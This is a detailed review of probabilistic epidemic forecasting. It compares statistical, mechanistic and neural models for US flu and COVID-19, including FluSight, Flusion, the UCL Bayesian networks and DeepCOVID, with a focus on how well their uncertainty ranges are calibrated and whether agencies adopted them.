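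In the ILI seasons, statistical models generally did better than both mechanistic and machine-learning ones. In the hospital-admission seasons there was no consistent difference.

Poor scores may be a simpler explanation for slow adoption than missing ranges. Before the pandemic, the machine-learning entries in FluSight included probabilities, as all entries did, but still tended to lose to simpler methods. An official who chose purely on past scores had no reason to pick one. The two explanations overlap somewhat, since the logarithmic score penalizes badly judged ranges as well as bad central estimates, so poor ranges may account for part of the shortfall. Machine learning also includes methods other than neural networks, so these results are only indirect evidence about neural networks.

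The labels are also unreliable for individual models. In their 2022–23 results, Mathis and colleagues label InfluPaint, a neural model, "statistical". Two other entries that season have the AI/ML label. MIGHTE-Nsemble, which blends several methods, had a relative WIS of 0.73 and 95% intervals that contained 82% of outcomes, both close to the CDC ensemble's figures. VTSanghani-ExogModel barely beat the baseline, with a relative WIS of 0.98, and its 95% intervals contained 61% of outcomes.

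Hines and colleagues also found that teams that had taken part for more years tended to forecast better, and the link was statistically significant in four seasons. Practice may have improved their forecasts, or teams that did badly may have stopped entering, and the correlation can't show which. Either way, a newcomer with a well-designed network is at a disadvantage against groups that have spent years learning the problems in the data.

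CDC's ensemble was among the top performers in all ten seasons. That is a better argument for using it than any single season's ranking, because the best individual model changes from year to year, and officials choosing in November can't know which one will have done best by June. MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, the mechanistic model that came first in 2022–23, had done slightly worse than the baseline in 2021–22. Only one entry, Carnegie Mellon's CMU-TimeSeries, beat the ensemble in both seasons.

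The ensemble did less well in the most recent season. According to CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026), 34 teams submitted 53 models, 39 of which submitted enough forecasts for CDC to score. The ensemble ranked seventh, whereas only one of 28 models had beaten it two seasons earlier. Google's entry came first, according to *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (Shamsi, 2026). The ensemble was still one of the 12 models that did better than the baseline in every state and territory scored. That consistency matters to an agency that has to publish forecasts for Alaska as well as California.

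The ensemble's intervals failed around the turning points, as they had in November 2022. National admissions peaked above 40,000 in the week ending 27 December 2025, and both the 50% and 95% intervals missed the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January. The same thing happens most years. In 2023–24 the 50% intervals missed the November rise and the January decline, and CDC found the lowest coverage in the week of the peak. Mathis and colleagues attribute this to the models disagreeing about when the turn will come, which makes the combined forecast too low while cases are climbing and too high while they are dropping.

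No family of models has solved this. From October 2022 to January 2023, as admissions shot up and peaked, only one entry kept the coverage of its 95% intervals above 80%, and its name was LUcompUncertLab-humanjudgment. (It submitted too few forecasts to make the season's rankings.)

### Flusion, a winner with ranges and no neural network

Ray and colleagues' group at the University of Massachusetts developed Flusion with Russell Wolfinger of the software company JMP. Wolfinger had co-written the winning entry in the M5 retail competition's uncertainty section, and Flusion follows that entry's approach closely. Flusion uses gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees into a forecast. Each tree sorts cases with yes-or-no questions, such as whether Christmas is less than two weeks away, and assigns a value to each group. The software fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier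 trees.

To get a range, the team changed what counts as an error. For a quantile at level α with forecast value q and outcome z, the quantile score is

$$\mathrm{QS}_\alpha = \alpha\,(z-q)\ \text{if } z\ge q,\qquad (1-\alpha)\,(q-z)\ \text{if } z<q$$

If the forecast for the 95% quantile is 700 admissions, the score is 0.95 × 100 = 95 when 800 people are admitted and 0.05 × 100 = 5 when 600 are. The penalty for forecasting too low is 19 times the penalty for forecasting too high by the same amount, so training pushes q up to the 95% quantile, as the interval score does. Ray and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the 23 levels and repeated each fit 100 times, each time on a random 70% of past seasons. They used the median of the 100 results, so one set of forecasts required 2,300 fits.

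The WIS is twice the average of the 23 quantile scores, so this procedure trains the model on the same score FluSight uses to evaluate forecasts. The procedure doesn't require decision trees. Smyl's M4 network learned its intervals from a similar score, which is another reason to doubt that missing ranges are an inherent limitation of neural networks.

Flusion averages the quantiles of three models. Two use gradient boosting, one of them without any information about the current level of flu. The third is a Bayesian autoregression, a statistical model that predicts each week from the previous eight and treats its coefficients as uncertain. It also has an input that rises around Christmas, when flu usually peaks. The gradient-boosting software, LightGBM, is on CDC's list of keywords for labeling a model AI/ML. But LightGBM builds decision trees, and no part of Flusion is a neural network,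 so its success in flu forecasting is not evidence for neural networks.

The team's main difficulty was a shortage of data. At the start of 2023–24, the hospital series contained only one season that looked like ordinary flu, so the team added two older measures. One is the rate of confirmed flu admissions at a selected set of hospitals. The other is the ILI rate multiplied by the share of flu tests that come back positive. If 5% of visits are for flu-like illness and 20% of tests are positive, the product is 1%. The team rescaled all three series to make them comparable, then trained the gradient-boosting models on all series and locations at once, so a pattern from Ohio's clinics in 2015 could inform a forecast of hospital admissions in Maine.

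Flusion had a relative WIS of 0.61, compared with 0.73 for the CDC ensemble. Its 95% intervals contained 96.7% of outcomes and its 50% intervals contained 58.3%, so they were slightly too wide, which is rare in this field. Flusion typically missed the second peak that many northern states had in late February or early March, forecasting a continued decline instead.

After the season, Ray and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out what had mattered. The main gradient-boosting model alone would still have come first, at about 0.63. The autoregression alone would have come third. The large losses came from taking data away:

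| Version of the main gradient-boosting model | Relative WIS | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three data series, all locations together | 0.63 | 53% | 95% |
| All three series, each state separately | 0.78 | 33% | 89% |
| Hospital admissions only, all locations together | 0.86 | 36% | 84% |

The method for producing the range was the same in all three rows. The intervals were almost perfectly calibrated with plenty of history but overconfident with little, because the training data covered too few winters to show how much winters vary. A neural network with the same loss function and the same short series would probably have the same problem. The comparison is retrospective and covers a single season, but it suggests that when neural networks estimate uncertainty poorly, the cause is sometimes too little data rather than a limitation of the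 networks.

### The flu test in neural forecasting papers

Researchers who design general-purpose neural forecasters also use flu data, usually as one of a standard set of test series alongside electricity use, road traffic and weather. In *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, Jafari, Fox and colleagues at the University of Virginia trace the practice to a network called TimesNet, whose designers gave it 36 weeks of the weekly ILI rate for the whole United States and had it forecast the next 24, 36, 48 or 60 weeks. The designers of later networks, including PatchTST, iTransformer and Time-LLM, copied this set-up so that their results would be comparable.

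A 60-week forecast from early November runs past the coming winter and into January of the next one. Nobody can know that far ahead whether a flu season will peak in December or February. The usual score, mean squared error, favours an average of the possibilities, so the best-scoring forecast is a broad, low hump that looks like no real winter. A network can score well by learning roughly what an average year looks like, which a health department already knows.

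The table sets the two kinds of test side by side, with the more realistic one that Jafari and colleagues built in response.

| | FluSight, 2025–26 | Common neural benchmark | Jafari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to forecast | Flu hospital admissions | ILI rate | ILI rate and flu hospital admissions |
| Where | States, D.C., Puerto Rico and the whole country | The whole country | Ten regions |
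| How far ahead | Current week and next three | 24 to 60 weeks | One to four weeks |
| Form of the answer | 23 quantiles | One number | One number |
| Main score | Relative WIS | Mean squared error | Mean squared error |
| Timing | Prospective | Retrospective | Retrospective |

Jafari and colleagues also criticize the benchmark because its long horizons leave few independent periods to test on and its set-up ignores data revisions. They add that papers report different scores for the same network under settings described as the same, which makes it hard to tell an advance from a difference in tuning.

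Their own study compares 17 neural models on about twenty years of weekly ILI rates for each of the US health department's ten regions. They used only the figures available on each forecast date, which excludes later corrections. Several of the models are time-series foundation models, which developers train on a large and varied collection of series and then apply to a new series with little or no further training. Some of them borrow from language models. Chronos divides the possible values into bins and treats each bin as a word, so forecasting becomes predicting the next word. Time-LLM converts stretches of numbers into a form that an existing language model can process, without changing that model's weights.

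The results below are mean squared errors on later years from the same regions. Lower is better.

| Model | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead | Average, weeks 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiFoundationCore (combines several pretrained forecasters) | 0.118 | 0.627 | 0.382 |
| PatchTST, pretrained on flu hospital admissions | 0.124 | 0.678 | 0.412 |
| PatchTST, no pretraining | 0.129 | 0.722 | 0.439 |
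| LSTM (an older type of network), all four weeks at once | 0.145 | 0.735 | 0.449 |
| Chronos, best version | 0.151 | 1.247 | 0.683 |
| Time-LLM | 0.394 | 1.050 | 0.724 |
| ARIMA (statistical) | 0.145 | 1.981 | 0.962 |

The top-ranked model, MultiFoundationCore, is the Virginia group's own, so another group should repeat the comparison. The rest of the ranking is more persuasive because the group had less stake in it. Time-LLM's published scores on the old flu benchmark were strong, but here it ranked near the bottom. TimesNet, whose paper introduced that benchmark, also ranked near the bottom, with an average of 0.737. Accuracy at 24 to 60 weeks ahead is evidently a poor guide to accuracy at one to four weeks.

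Neural networks' advantage over ARIMA depends on how far ahead they forecast. One week ahead, ARIMA matches the LSTM and beats Chronos and Time-LLM. Four weeks ahead, its error is three times that of the best network, and it does only slightly better than always forecasting the historical average. These results are consistent with the ten-season review, in which statistical models usually beat machine learning before the pandemic. FluSight's statistical entries come from teams who have tuned them for years, so they are harder to beat than a stock ARIMA.

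Extra training data helped, as it had helped Flusion. PatchTST's average error fell from 0.439 to 0.412 after pretraining on flu hospital admissions. It fell to 0.415 with pretraining on the M4 competition's series instead, and to 0.422 with data on how full California's road lanes were. The gains were largest in forecasts three and four weeks ahead. The comparison with Chronos is a little unfair, at least in a separate test one week ahead, because PatchTST had trained on flu data and Chronos had not. Time-LLM's error in that test was 10.4 without training on flu and 0.34 with it.

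Jafari and colleagues call their study a point-forecasting study and score only point forecasts. Two of the models they ran, Chronos and the Temporal Fusion Transformer, are designed to give probabilistic forecasts, so they could have reported ranges too. They also praise MultiFoundationCore for forecasts that "stay calibrated as the horizon stretches", but squared error doesn't measure calibration.

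The models might well rank differently under WIS, the score FluSight uses. In the 2023–24 results that Ray and colleagues published, one anonymous entry ranked sixth of 30 by the error of its median forecast and eighteenth by WIS. Its 95% intervals contained only 79% of outcomes.

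## A Bayesian neural network for US flu rates

The University College London group partly blames the limited use of neural networks on missing uncertainty ranges, and it has built networks that provide them. Morris and colleagues forecast the national US ILI rate over four winters, 2015–16 to 2018–19, with a full probability distribution for every forecast. Their work shows how a modeller can add both kinds of uncertainty to a network and how far an official could have trusted the forecasts.

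### Inputs that arrive two weeks apart

The networks use past ILI rates and the daily share of US Google searches made up by particular queries. The group began with 20,856 health-related queries. For each test season, it ranked them by how closely they had tracked the ILI rate over the previous five seasons and how closely their meaning related to flu. The second measure removes searches such as "skiing", which rise every winter for other reasons. The networks used the top 20 to 150 queries, and the list changed each season, whereas Google's abandoned tracker, Google Flu Trends, kept the same queries for years.

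The ILI rates are weekly, so the group drew a smooth curve through them and read off a value for each day. This gives seven times as many training examples but hardly any new information.

Search data take about a day to arrive, while the group assumes that ILI rates arrive 14 days late. It counts the forecast horizon from the last published ILI rate, which was accepted practice in the field. Only the "21-day" and "28-day" forecasts therefore predict future rates, one and two weeks ahead. A "14-day" forecast estimates the current rate. A "7-day" forecast estimates the rate a week ago, and some of the networks use searches from after that date to make it.

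### Three networks

The simplest of the three, a feedforward network, takes the last 56 days of inputs as one long list, and its structure does not encode their order. The simple recurrent network takes the same inputs one day at a time and updates a set of internal numbers, called the hidden state, that carries information from earlier days. After the last day, a final layer turns the hidden state into a forecast. Both networks need separate training for each horizon.

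The iterative recurrent network, or IRNN, forecasts one day at a time and uses each forecast as input for the next, so one trained network covers every horizon. It works in three phases:

1. For the 56 days up to the last published ILI rate, it takes in the real ILI rates and search data and only updates its hidden state.
2. For the next 14 days there are search data but no ILI rates. The network estimates each day's ILI rate, and the estimate goes back in alongside that day's real search data.
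3. After that there are no data of either kind. The network forecasts both the ILI rate and the searches, and both forecasts go back in, up to day 28.

### From one number to a range

The last layer outputs a mean and a standard deviation to capture data uncertainty, as in the two-unit network described earlier. To capture model uncertainty, the group made this layer Bayesian, so each of its weights is a normal distribution instead of a single number. Training adjusts the mean and standard deviation of each weight. The earlier layers keep ordinary weights because the group found that this made training faster and more stable.

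To make a forecast, a program draws one value for every weight in the last layer, runs the network and records the mean and standard deviation that come out. It then draws again. It makes at least 20 draws and stops when ten more change the average forecast by no more than 0.1%. With K draws, where draw k gives a mean ŷₖ and a standard deviation σₖ, the final forecast is the average of the means, and its variance is

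$$\hat\sigma^2=\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat y_k^2-\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat y_k\right)^2\right]+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

The part in square brackets is the variance between the draws, which is the model uncertainty. The last term is the average of the variances within the draws, which is the data uncertainty.

Suppose three draws give ILI rates of 3.0%, 3.4% and 3.8%, with standard deviations of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The forecast is their mean, 3.4%. The variance between the draws is 0.107 and the average variance within them is 0.167, so the total is 0.273 and the standard deviation is 0.52. The 90% interval runs from about 2.5% to 4.3%. With data uncertainty alone, it would run from about 2.7% to 4.1%.

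Bayes' theorem defines the right distribution for the weights, but nobody can calculate it exactly for a network like this. The group used variational inference, which restricts the weights to normal distributions and looks for the best ones. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(D\mid\Phi)\right]-\xi\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[q(\Phi)\,\|\,p(\Phi)\right]$$

where D is the training data, Φ the weights, q their distribution after training and p the prior, which is the distribution assumed before training. The first term is higher when weights drawn from q make the observed ILI rates probable. The second is a penalty that grows as q moves away from the prior, and ξ sets its strength.

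The prior is a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of at most 0.1, so the model starts by assuming that each weight is small. The prior dominates when data are scarce, and the fit to the data matters more as data accumulate. Morris explains that without the penalty for departing from the prior, each weight's distribution would shrink to a single value and the model uncertainty would disappear.

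Strict Bayesian inference fixes the strength of the penalty, but the group tuned it, along with the width of the prior, by testing on the five seasons before the first test season. The width of the range therefore depends partly on tuning. The group also trained each network ten times from different starting values and averaged the ten means and the ten variances. This gave the best forecasts, but the final range leaves out the disagreement between the ten networks, which is arguably also model uncertainty.

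In *Estimating the Uncertainty of Neural Network Forecasts for Influenza Prevalence*, Morris, Hayes and colleagues (2021) used 14 years of English data to compare ordinary networks with versions that modelled data uncertainty, model uncertainty or both. Modelling both worked better than modelling either alone, and the forecasts were about as accurate as those of networks that gave no uncertainty range.

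Morris gives reasons for avoiding other ways to get a range. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network for each forecast, is very easy to add, but its range does not narrow as training data accumulate. Conformal prediction builds intervals from past errors and guarantees their coverage only if future seasons resemble past ones. Morris judged that training a network on many quantiles would need more data than flu provides. Flusion later produced good quantiles for flu with decision trees, but only by pooling many series.

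### Four winters

The group's main scores were the mean absolute error (MAE), the CRPS and skill. MAE is the average miss of the central forecast, here in percentage points of the ILI rate. The CRPS, which ECMWF used to train AIFS ENS, is the average distance between the outcome and a random draw from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two such draws. Lower scores are better. For example, if a normal forecast is centred on 3% and the outcome is 3.5%, the forecast scores 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.5, 0.44 with an overconfident standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.52 with a very vague one of 2.

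Skill, the measure used in FluSight's earlier seasons, is based here on the probability forecast for rates within about half a percentage point of the outcome. Higher is better, and a very poor forecast in one week lowers the average sharply.

| Horizon | Network | MAE | CRPS | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days (a week ago) | Iterative | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| | Simple recurrent | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
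| | Feedforward | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| 14 days (today) | Iterative | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| | Simple recurrent | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| | Feedforward | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 21 days (next week) | Iterative | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| | Simple recurrent | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| | Feedforward | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| 28 days (in two weeks) | Iterative | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| | Simple recurrent | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
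| | Feedforward | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The simple recurrent network does best at 7 days because it uses searches from after the target date and the IRNN does not. At every longer horizon, the IRNN does better on all three scores.

The averages don't show how much worse the forecasts were in the winter of 2017–18, the hardest to forecast. At 28 days ahead, the IRNN's skill fell to 0.27 and the simple recurrent network's to 0.06. The simple network's forecasts included an uncertainty range, but they typically gave a 6% chance to rates close to what occurred, which would have badly misled an official who relied on them.

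To check calibration, the group plotted the stated probability of each interval against the share of outcomes that fell inside it. The feedforward network was underconfident, with ranges that were too wide, and the simple recurrent network was overconfident. The IRNN lay between them and was the best calibrated beyond 7 days, though its own calibration was worst at 28 days. All three networks estimated uncertainty the same way, so a Bayesian layer does not guarantee well-calibrated ranges.

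### The comparison with Dante

Dante is a statistical model that won CDC's FluSight challenge. It splits each state's ILI rate into a pattern common to all states and seasons, one for the state, one for the season, and one for that state in that season. Each can drift from week to week. Dante also estimates how noisy each state's reports are, and combines the state forecasts, weighted by population, into a national one. It is also Bayesian, and produces its forecast range by sampling many possible parameter values.

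To make the comparison fair, Morris and colleagues withheld searches made after the date of the last ILI rate. They also let their networks train on seasons after the one being forecast, which is impossible in real-time forecasting, because Dante's published version does this and performed very badly without it. Averaged over all results, the networks had 11.93% higher skill and 4.97% lower error than Dante.

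| Horizon | Skill, Dante | Skill, networks | MAE, Dante | MAE, networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 14 days | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 21 days | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 28 days | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The networks' advantage over Dante comes entirely from the middle two horizons and varies by winter. The networks had the lower average error in 2015–16 and 2017–18, and Dante did in 2016–17 and 2018–19. Without 2017–18, Dante's error is about 7% lower than the networks'. Morris and colleagues suggest that search data help most in unusual seasons, and point out that 2015–16 was the winter least like earlier ones. That may be right, but four winters are too few to tell.

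Some of the remaining differences favoured Dante, which used figures from 63 regions and retrained before every forecast, while the networks had a single national series and trained once per season. The scoring may have favoured the networks. The CRPS could not be calculated from Dante's output, so skill was the only score that took the range into account, and Morris concedes that skill is not strictly proper. Because skill counts any value within half a point of the actual figure as correct, a forecaster gets the best expected score by submitting a range somewhat narrower than the one they believe. Dante's ranges were sometimes more than twice as wide as the IRNN's.

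Search data also contribute more to the result than the neural architecture does. In the thesis, the IRNN without search data had an average skill of 0.35, below Dante's 0.43, and did worse than Dante at every horizon.

### Whose range was better?

In the 2023 comparison, Dante was better calibrated than the IRNN. Morris and colleagues attribute this to Dante's wide ranges and argue that calibration is "less important" when a model's errors are larger. In the thesis, the IRNN was better calibrated. The area between its calibration curve and the ideal line was 0.07, against 0.09 for Dante (lower is better), though the two models tied at 28 days. But this was a different test, because the networks in the thesis had the fresher search data and were not trained on later seasons. The area also treats ranges that are too wide and too narrow as equally bad, which a hospital would not.

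The thesis also explains why the IRNN's range fails to widen much as the forecast extends further ahead. The network draws new weights at every daily step, so draws that push the forecast up tend to cancel draws that push it down. Morris illustrates this with a toy model that adds an average of 1 at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the model draws a new step size every time, the standard deviation of its total after 100 steps is 0.1 × √100 = 1. If it draws one step size at the start and keeps it, the standard deviation is 0.1 × 100 = 10. The second method represents model uncertainty better, because a model that has learned the wrong growth rate will be wrong in the same direction every day.

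Morris therefore built a version that has distributions over all its weights, not only those in the last layer, and draws them once per forecast. Its ranges do widen with the horizon, and its calibration area fell to 0.06. Its average skill stayed the same, but its central forecasts got worse by about 8%. In 2017–18, the winter that mattered most, the new version was worse calibrated than the original at 28 days, with a calibration area of 0.17 compared with 0.12. Dante's was 0.08.

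The best choice between such models depends on how an agency will use the forecasts. Suppose two forecasts are both centred on an ILI rate of 4%, one with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other of 1. The chance of a rate above 5% is about 2% under the first and 16% under the second. If preparing for such a rate costs a tenth of the harm it would prevent, the agency should prepare under the second forecast but not the first. If the narrower range is wrong, high rates will surprise the agency more often than it expected, and a slightly better central forecast won't make up for that. In the 2023 test, Dante's wider ranges were the safer choice for deciding how much antiviral medicine to stock, but the networks were better for judging current flu levels, especially with fresh search data.

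An agency could also use a model's record to widen a range that has been consistently too narrow, but it would need new information to sharpen a vague forecast. This is a good reason to prefer the more accurate model only if the error in its range is stable, and the IRNN's calibration changed a good deal from winter to winter.

### Neural networks inside an epidemic model

In the thesis, Morris also tries to combine neural networks with mechanistic models. These models usually use differential equations to set the rates at which people move between groups. In a neural differential equation, a network supplies some or all of those rates. Morris built eight such models. The most basic kept the two standard rates, for infection and recovery, fixed. In others, a network varied the rates through the season, and in some, a second network added a correction.

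The range of forecasts comes from uncertainty about the starting point. A neural network takes in five weeks of ILI rates and outputs a distribution over the shares of people who are susceptible and infected. The program draws many starting points from this distribution and simulates forward from each one. The starting point is uncertain because nobody can measure how many people are susceptible to flu. The models are also sensitive, and in one trial a 10% increase in the infection rate raised the peak by 150%.

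Without search data, the best of these models had an average skill of 0.40, against 0.35 for the IRNN. Their forecasts were least certain around the peak, when FluSight's ensemble has tended to understate uncertainty. In 2017–18, one of them slightly outperformed even the IRNN with search data on 28-day forecasts, with a skill of 0.23 against 0.21. Its ranges were usually too wide, but that winter they were close to perfectly calibrated.

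But Morris could not get the models to benefit from search data, and the two that used it overfitted. The full IRNN remained much more accurate, with an average skill of 0.49. The models also sometimes extrapolated the rise in ILI rates around Christmas, then treated the dip that followed as the season's peak. The mechanistic part did not always contribute much, either. In a fit to English data, it learned a negative infection rate, which is impossible, and the neural correction masked the error until Morris added a penalty on large corrections.

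### Whether an agency used it

Morris and colleagues write that a retrospective test is not enough to justify using their networks in official surveillance, and that real-time trials with public health organisations would have to come first. In September 2024, the impact statement in Morris's thesis still described the benefit to public health as potential. It named no agency that had used the networks, and the only impact it reported as achieved was the publication of the 2023 paper.

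A normal distribution yields all 23 of FluSight's quantiles directly, so the networks could have met the format, and the uncertainty range was probably not the obstacle to adoption by then. However, the networks forecast one national series, while FluSight calls for forecasts for every state. They also depended on search data from a private Google interface, and the group warns that access is not assured. The test used a single copy of CDC's ILI series, which CDC revises, so it did not reproduce the preliminary figures that forecasters work with each week.

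By the time the paper appeared in August 2023, FluSight had also spent two seasons forecasting hospital admissions instead of ILI rates. The networks had trained on at least eleven winters of ILI data, but the hospital series had only one winter that looked like ordinary flu.

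## Two Georgia Tech forecasters, for COVID-19 and for flu

When COVID-19 reached the United States, forecasters had no past season to learn from. In April 2020, with about a month of usable data, a group at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) began sending CDC weekly forecasts with uncertainty ranges from a neural network called DeepCOVID. The following year, members of the same group published EpiFNP, a neural network for flu built mainly to give better ranges. DeepCOVID has a year and a half of scores from live forecasting, while EpiFNP's results come from past seasons.

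CDC collected the COVID-19 forecasts through the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which it set up with a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Teams forecast deaths, hospital admissions and, from July 2020, cases. A team could submit a point forecast alone, but the Hub's ensemble, which CDC used in its public communications, included only forecasts with a full set of quantiles.

### How DeepCOVID produced a range

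DeepCOVID learned only from data and had no equations for transmission. In *DeepCOVID*, Rodríguez, Tabassum and colleagues (2021) list 24 signals they collected for the country, the 50 states and Washington D.C. Some were ordinary surveillance figures, such as confirmed cases, tests and occupied intensive-care beds. Others tracked behaviour, including visits to shops and workplaces and how often people's devices came near one another. The rest were digital thermometer readings and symptom surveys.

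Some data signals arrived one or two weeks late, and eleven states did not report new hospital admissions, so the group estimated them from figures such as the number of patients in hospital. To deal with the delays, it aligned the latest available figures for all signals, even when their dates differed.

The network was tiny, with about 330 adjustable numbers when it used all 24 signals. It took in the signals and the latest value of whatever it was forecasting, and passed them through layers of ten, five and two units. The group had considered recurrent networks, but a month of data was too little to train one.

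To get a range, the group used bootstrapping, an old statistical technique that reuses the same data many times:

1. A program draws a new training set at random from the past data. It can draw the same observation more than once, so some appear several times and others not at all.
2. It trains the network on that set from 20 different starting points and keeps the version that fits best.
3. It repeats this 80 times, which gives 80 networks and 80 forecasts for next week. Dropping the two highest and the two lowest leaves a range that holds 95% of them.
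4. For the week after, it picks one of the 80 forecasts at random, adds it to the training data as if it had already happened, and trains another 80 networks. It continues in this way up to four weeks ahead.

The fourth step carries the uncertainty in next week's forecast into the forecasts for later weeks. It also keeps the forecasts consistent from week to week, which a recurrent network would do automatically if there were enough data to train it.

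The spread of the 80 forecasts shows model uncertainty, which is how much the fitted network depends on which observations were in the training set. The procedure has no separate term for data uncertainty, the noise in next week's count itself, so the ranges were probably too narrow.

### Explanations for users

The group also wanted officials to see what a forecast was based on. It removed one set of signals, retrained everything, and measured how far the forecasts moved. If the shift was statistically significant, the group counted those signals as important. Users could look up the ranking of signals for their state on an interactive page.

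In the summer of 2020, DeepCOVID forecast a second national peak in deaths. Removing the mobility signals changed that forecast the most. The group was unsure whether mobility still reflected social distancing by July, but it became more confident because the testing signals pointed to a peak at the same time. The network still forecast a rise in California when surveillance, mobility or contact data were removed one at a time.

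The same method can show which signals improved past forecasts. Over three months, surveillance data such as confirmed cases and hospital figures made forecasts better in California and much worse in Texas, perhaps because data quality differed. A user can learn from such results what the network relies on, but not what is driving the epidemic.

### How it scored

Rodríguez and colleagues report on the forecasts they submitted between 8 June and 7 September 2020. For national deaths one and two weeks ahead, DeepCOVID's central forecasts had a smaller percentage error than the Hub's ensemble. The group scored its intervals at a single width, and the scores were close to the ensemble's. DeepCOVID anticipated the national peak and the California rise by three weeks, but the group chose these two examples itself, and state results were mixed.

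Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) ran a fuller, independent test in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*. They scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths in the 50 states, one to four weeks ahead, from April 2020 to October 2021. The table shows some of the models, with relative WIS calculated against a "same as last week" baseline.

| Model | Type | Relative WIS | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
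|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | Combination | 0.61 | 53% | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | Mechanistic | 0.63 | 56% | 93% |
| GT-DeepCOVID | Neural | 0.75 | 41% | 84% |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | Mechanistic | 0.77 | 37% | 71% |
| CMU-TimeSeries | Statistical | 0.78 | 42% | 77% |
| IHME-SEIR | Mechanistic | 0.79 | 25% | 59% |
| Baseline | Same as last week | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |
| UMich-RidgeTfReg | Statistical | 1.18 | 34% | 63% |
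| UCLA-SuEIR | Mechanistic | 1.37 | 9% | 31% |

DeepCOVID tied for fifth among the individual models. It was also one of only four models, counting the ensemble, that beat the baseline both one and four weeks ahead in at least three of the pandemic's four phases.

DeepCOVID's ranges contributed to that result. Its central forecasts had an average error 0.82 times the baseline's, compared with 0.72 for USC-SI_kJalpha, a University of Southern California model. But the Southern California model's 95% intervals contained only 52% of outcomes, and the two models had the same relative WIS. DeepCOVID was still overconfident, as most were, but less so than several well-known mechanistic and statistical models.

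DeepCOVID had been part of the Hub's ensemble from the start, and both CDC and the news site FiveThirtyEight showed its forecasts on their websites. This was a limited form of adoption. By 2021 about 41 models a week were forecasting deaths, and the ensemble took the median of their forecasts at each quantile, so a single model had little effect on the forecast that CDC published. CDC also helped fund the research.

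### What a new epidemic does to a range

A range that a model learns from the past is right only if the future varies as the past did. Suppose cases in a state have never grown by more than 40% in a week. The bootstrap draws all 80 training sets from those same weeks, so none of the 80 networks is trained on a week in which cases doubled. If a more contagious variant then makes cases double, the networks may well make similar forecasts that are all wrong, and the interval would be too narrow.

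The same applies to methods that don't use neural networks, including the Hub's baseline, which sets the spread of its predictions from past weekly changes. A mechanistic model can represent a variant or a lockdown explicitly, but only if its modellers include one. The Hub asked teams for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy, behaviour and the virus, but Cramer and colleagues found that most models assumed a particular course of events. Only seven of the 28 explicitly assumed that distancing or other behaviour would change.

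Death forecasts had an advantage here, because people usually test positive before they die and nearly all the models used case counts as an input. Still, models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. During the late-2020 wave in North Dakota and the summer 2021 wave in Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals contained at least 95%, but only because they were very wide.

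Cases have no such early signal, and the case forecasts did much worse. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts from July 2020 to December 2021. Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline for states, and 11 for the whole country. No model's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographical scale. The share of outcomes inside the 95% intervals fell below 50% as cases grew in the winter of 2020, the Delta wave of 2021 and the Omicron wave that followed.

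In November 2020, as the first of those waves began, the 95% intervals of even the ensemble's one-week-ahead forecasts contained fewer than half of the outcomes. CDC kept posting case forecasts until December 2021. The last set was the ensemble's worst by WIS, and in most places the number of cases fell outside the 95% interval at all four horizons. Lopez and colleagues, several of whom work at CDC, write that the agency stopped because of the repeated periods of low coverage.

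This is the clearest case so far of an agency acting on the quality of uncertainty ranges, which all the forecasts it withdrew included. The combined forecast that failed came mostly from mechanistic and statistical models, so the problem was not limited to neural networks. The case supports a broader version of the usual explanation, that officials need ranges that stay reliable when the situation changes. But CDC tolerated the failures for a year, which suggests that a poor range alone does not decide whether an agency uses a forecast.

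The baseline always forecasts no change, but it did better than most models when cases were rising or falling quickly because its intervals were wider. LNQ-ens1 had the best record on cases. It combined three machine-learning models with weights that its team set by hand each week, and its 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes for counties, states and the country. The team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so nobody knows how well the model's intervals would have covered cases during that wave.

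Reporting problems also made forecasting harder. States changed their definition of a case, home tests kept many infections out of the official count, and some health departments reported a backlog of deaths all in one week. A state's or territory's weekly death count was negative eleven times. But the main findings held when Lopez and colleagues repeated their analysis without the weeks whose counts had later changed, and again without weeks that looked like outliers. Fast growth and decline caused more trouble for forecasters than these reporting problems did.

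The lack of uncertainty estimates that critics find in neural forecasting was common across COVID-19 modeling outside the Hub. Lopez and colleagues cite a systematic review that found half of published COVID-19 models gave no probabilistic predictions and about a quarter reported no evaluation. Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022), in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, noted that forecasts from more than 100 models were available but little had been published about how well their uncertainty estimates performed.

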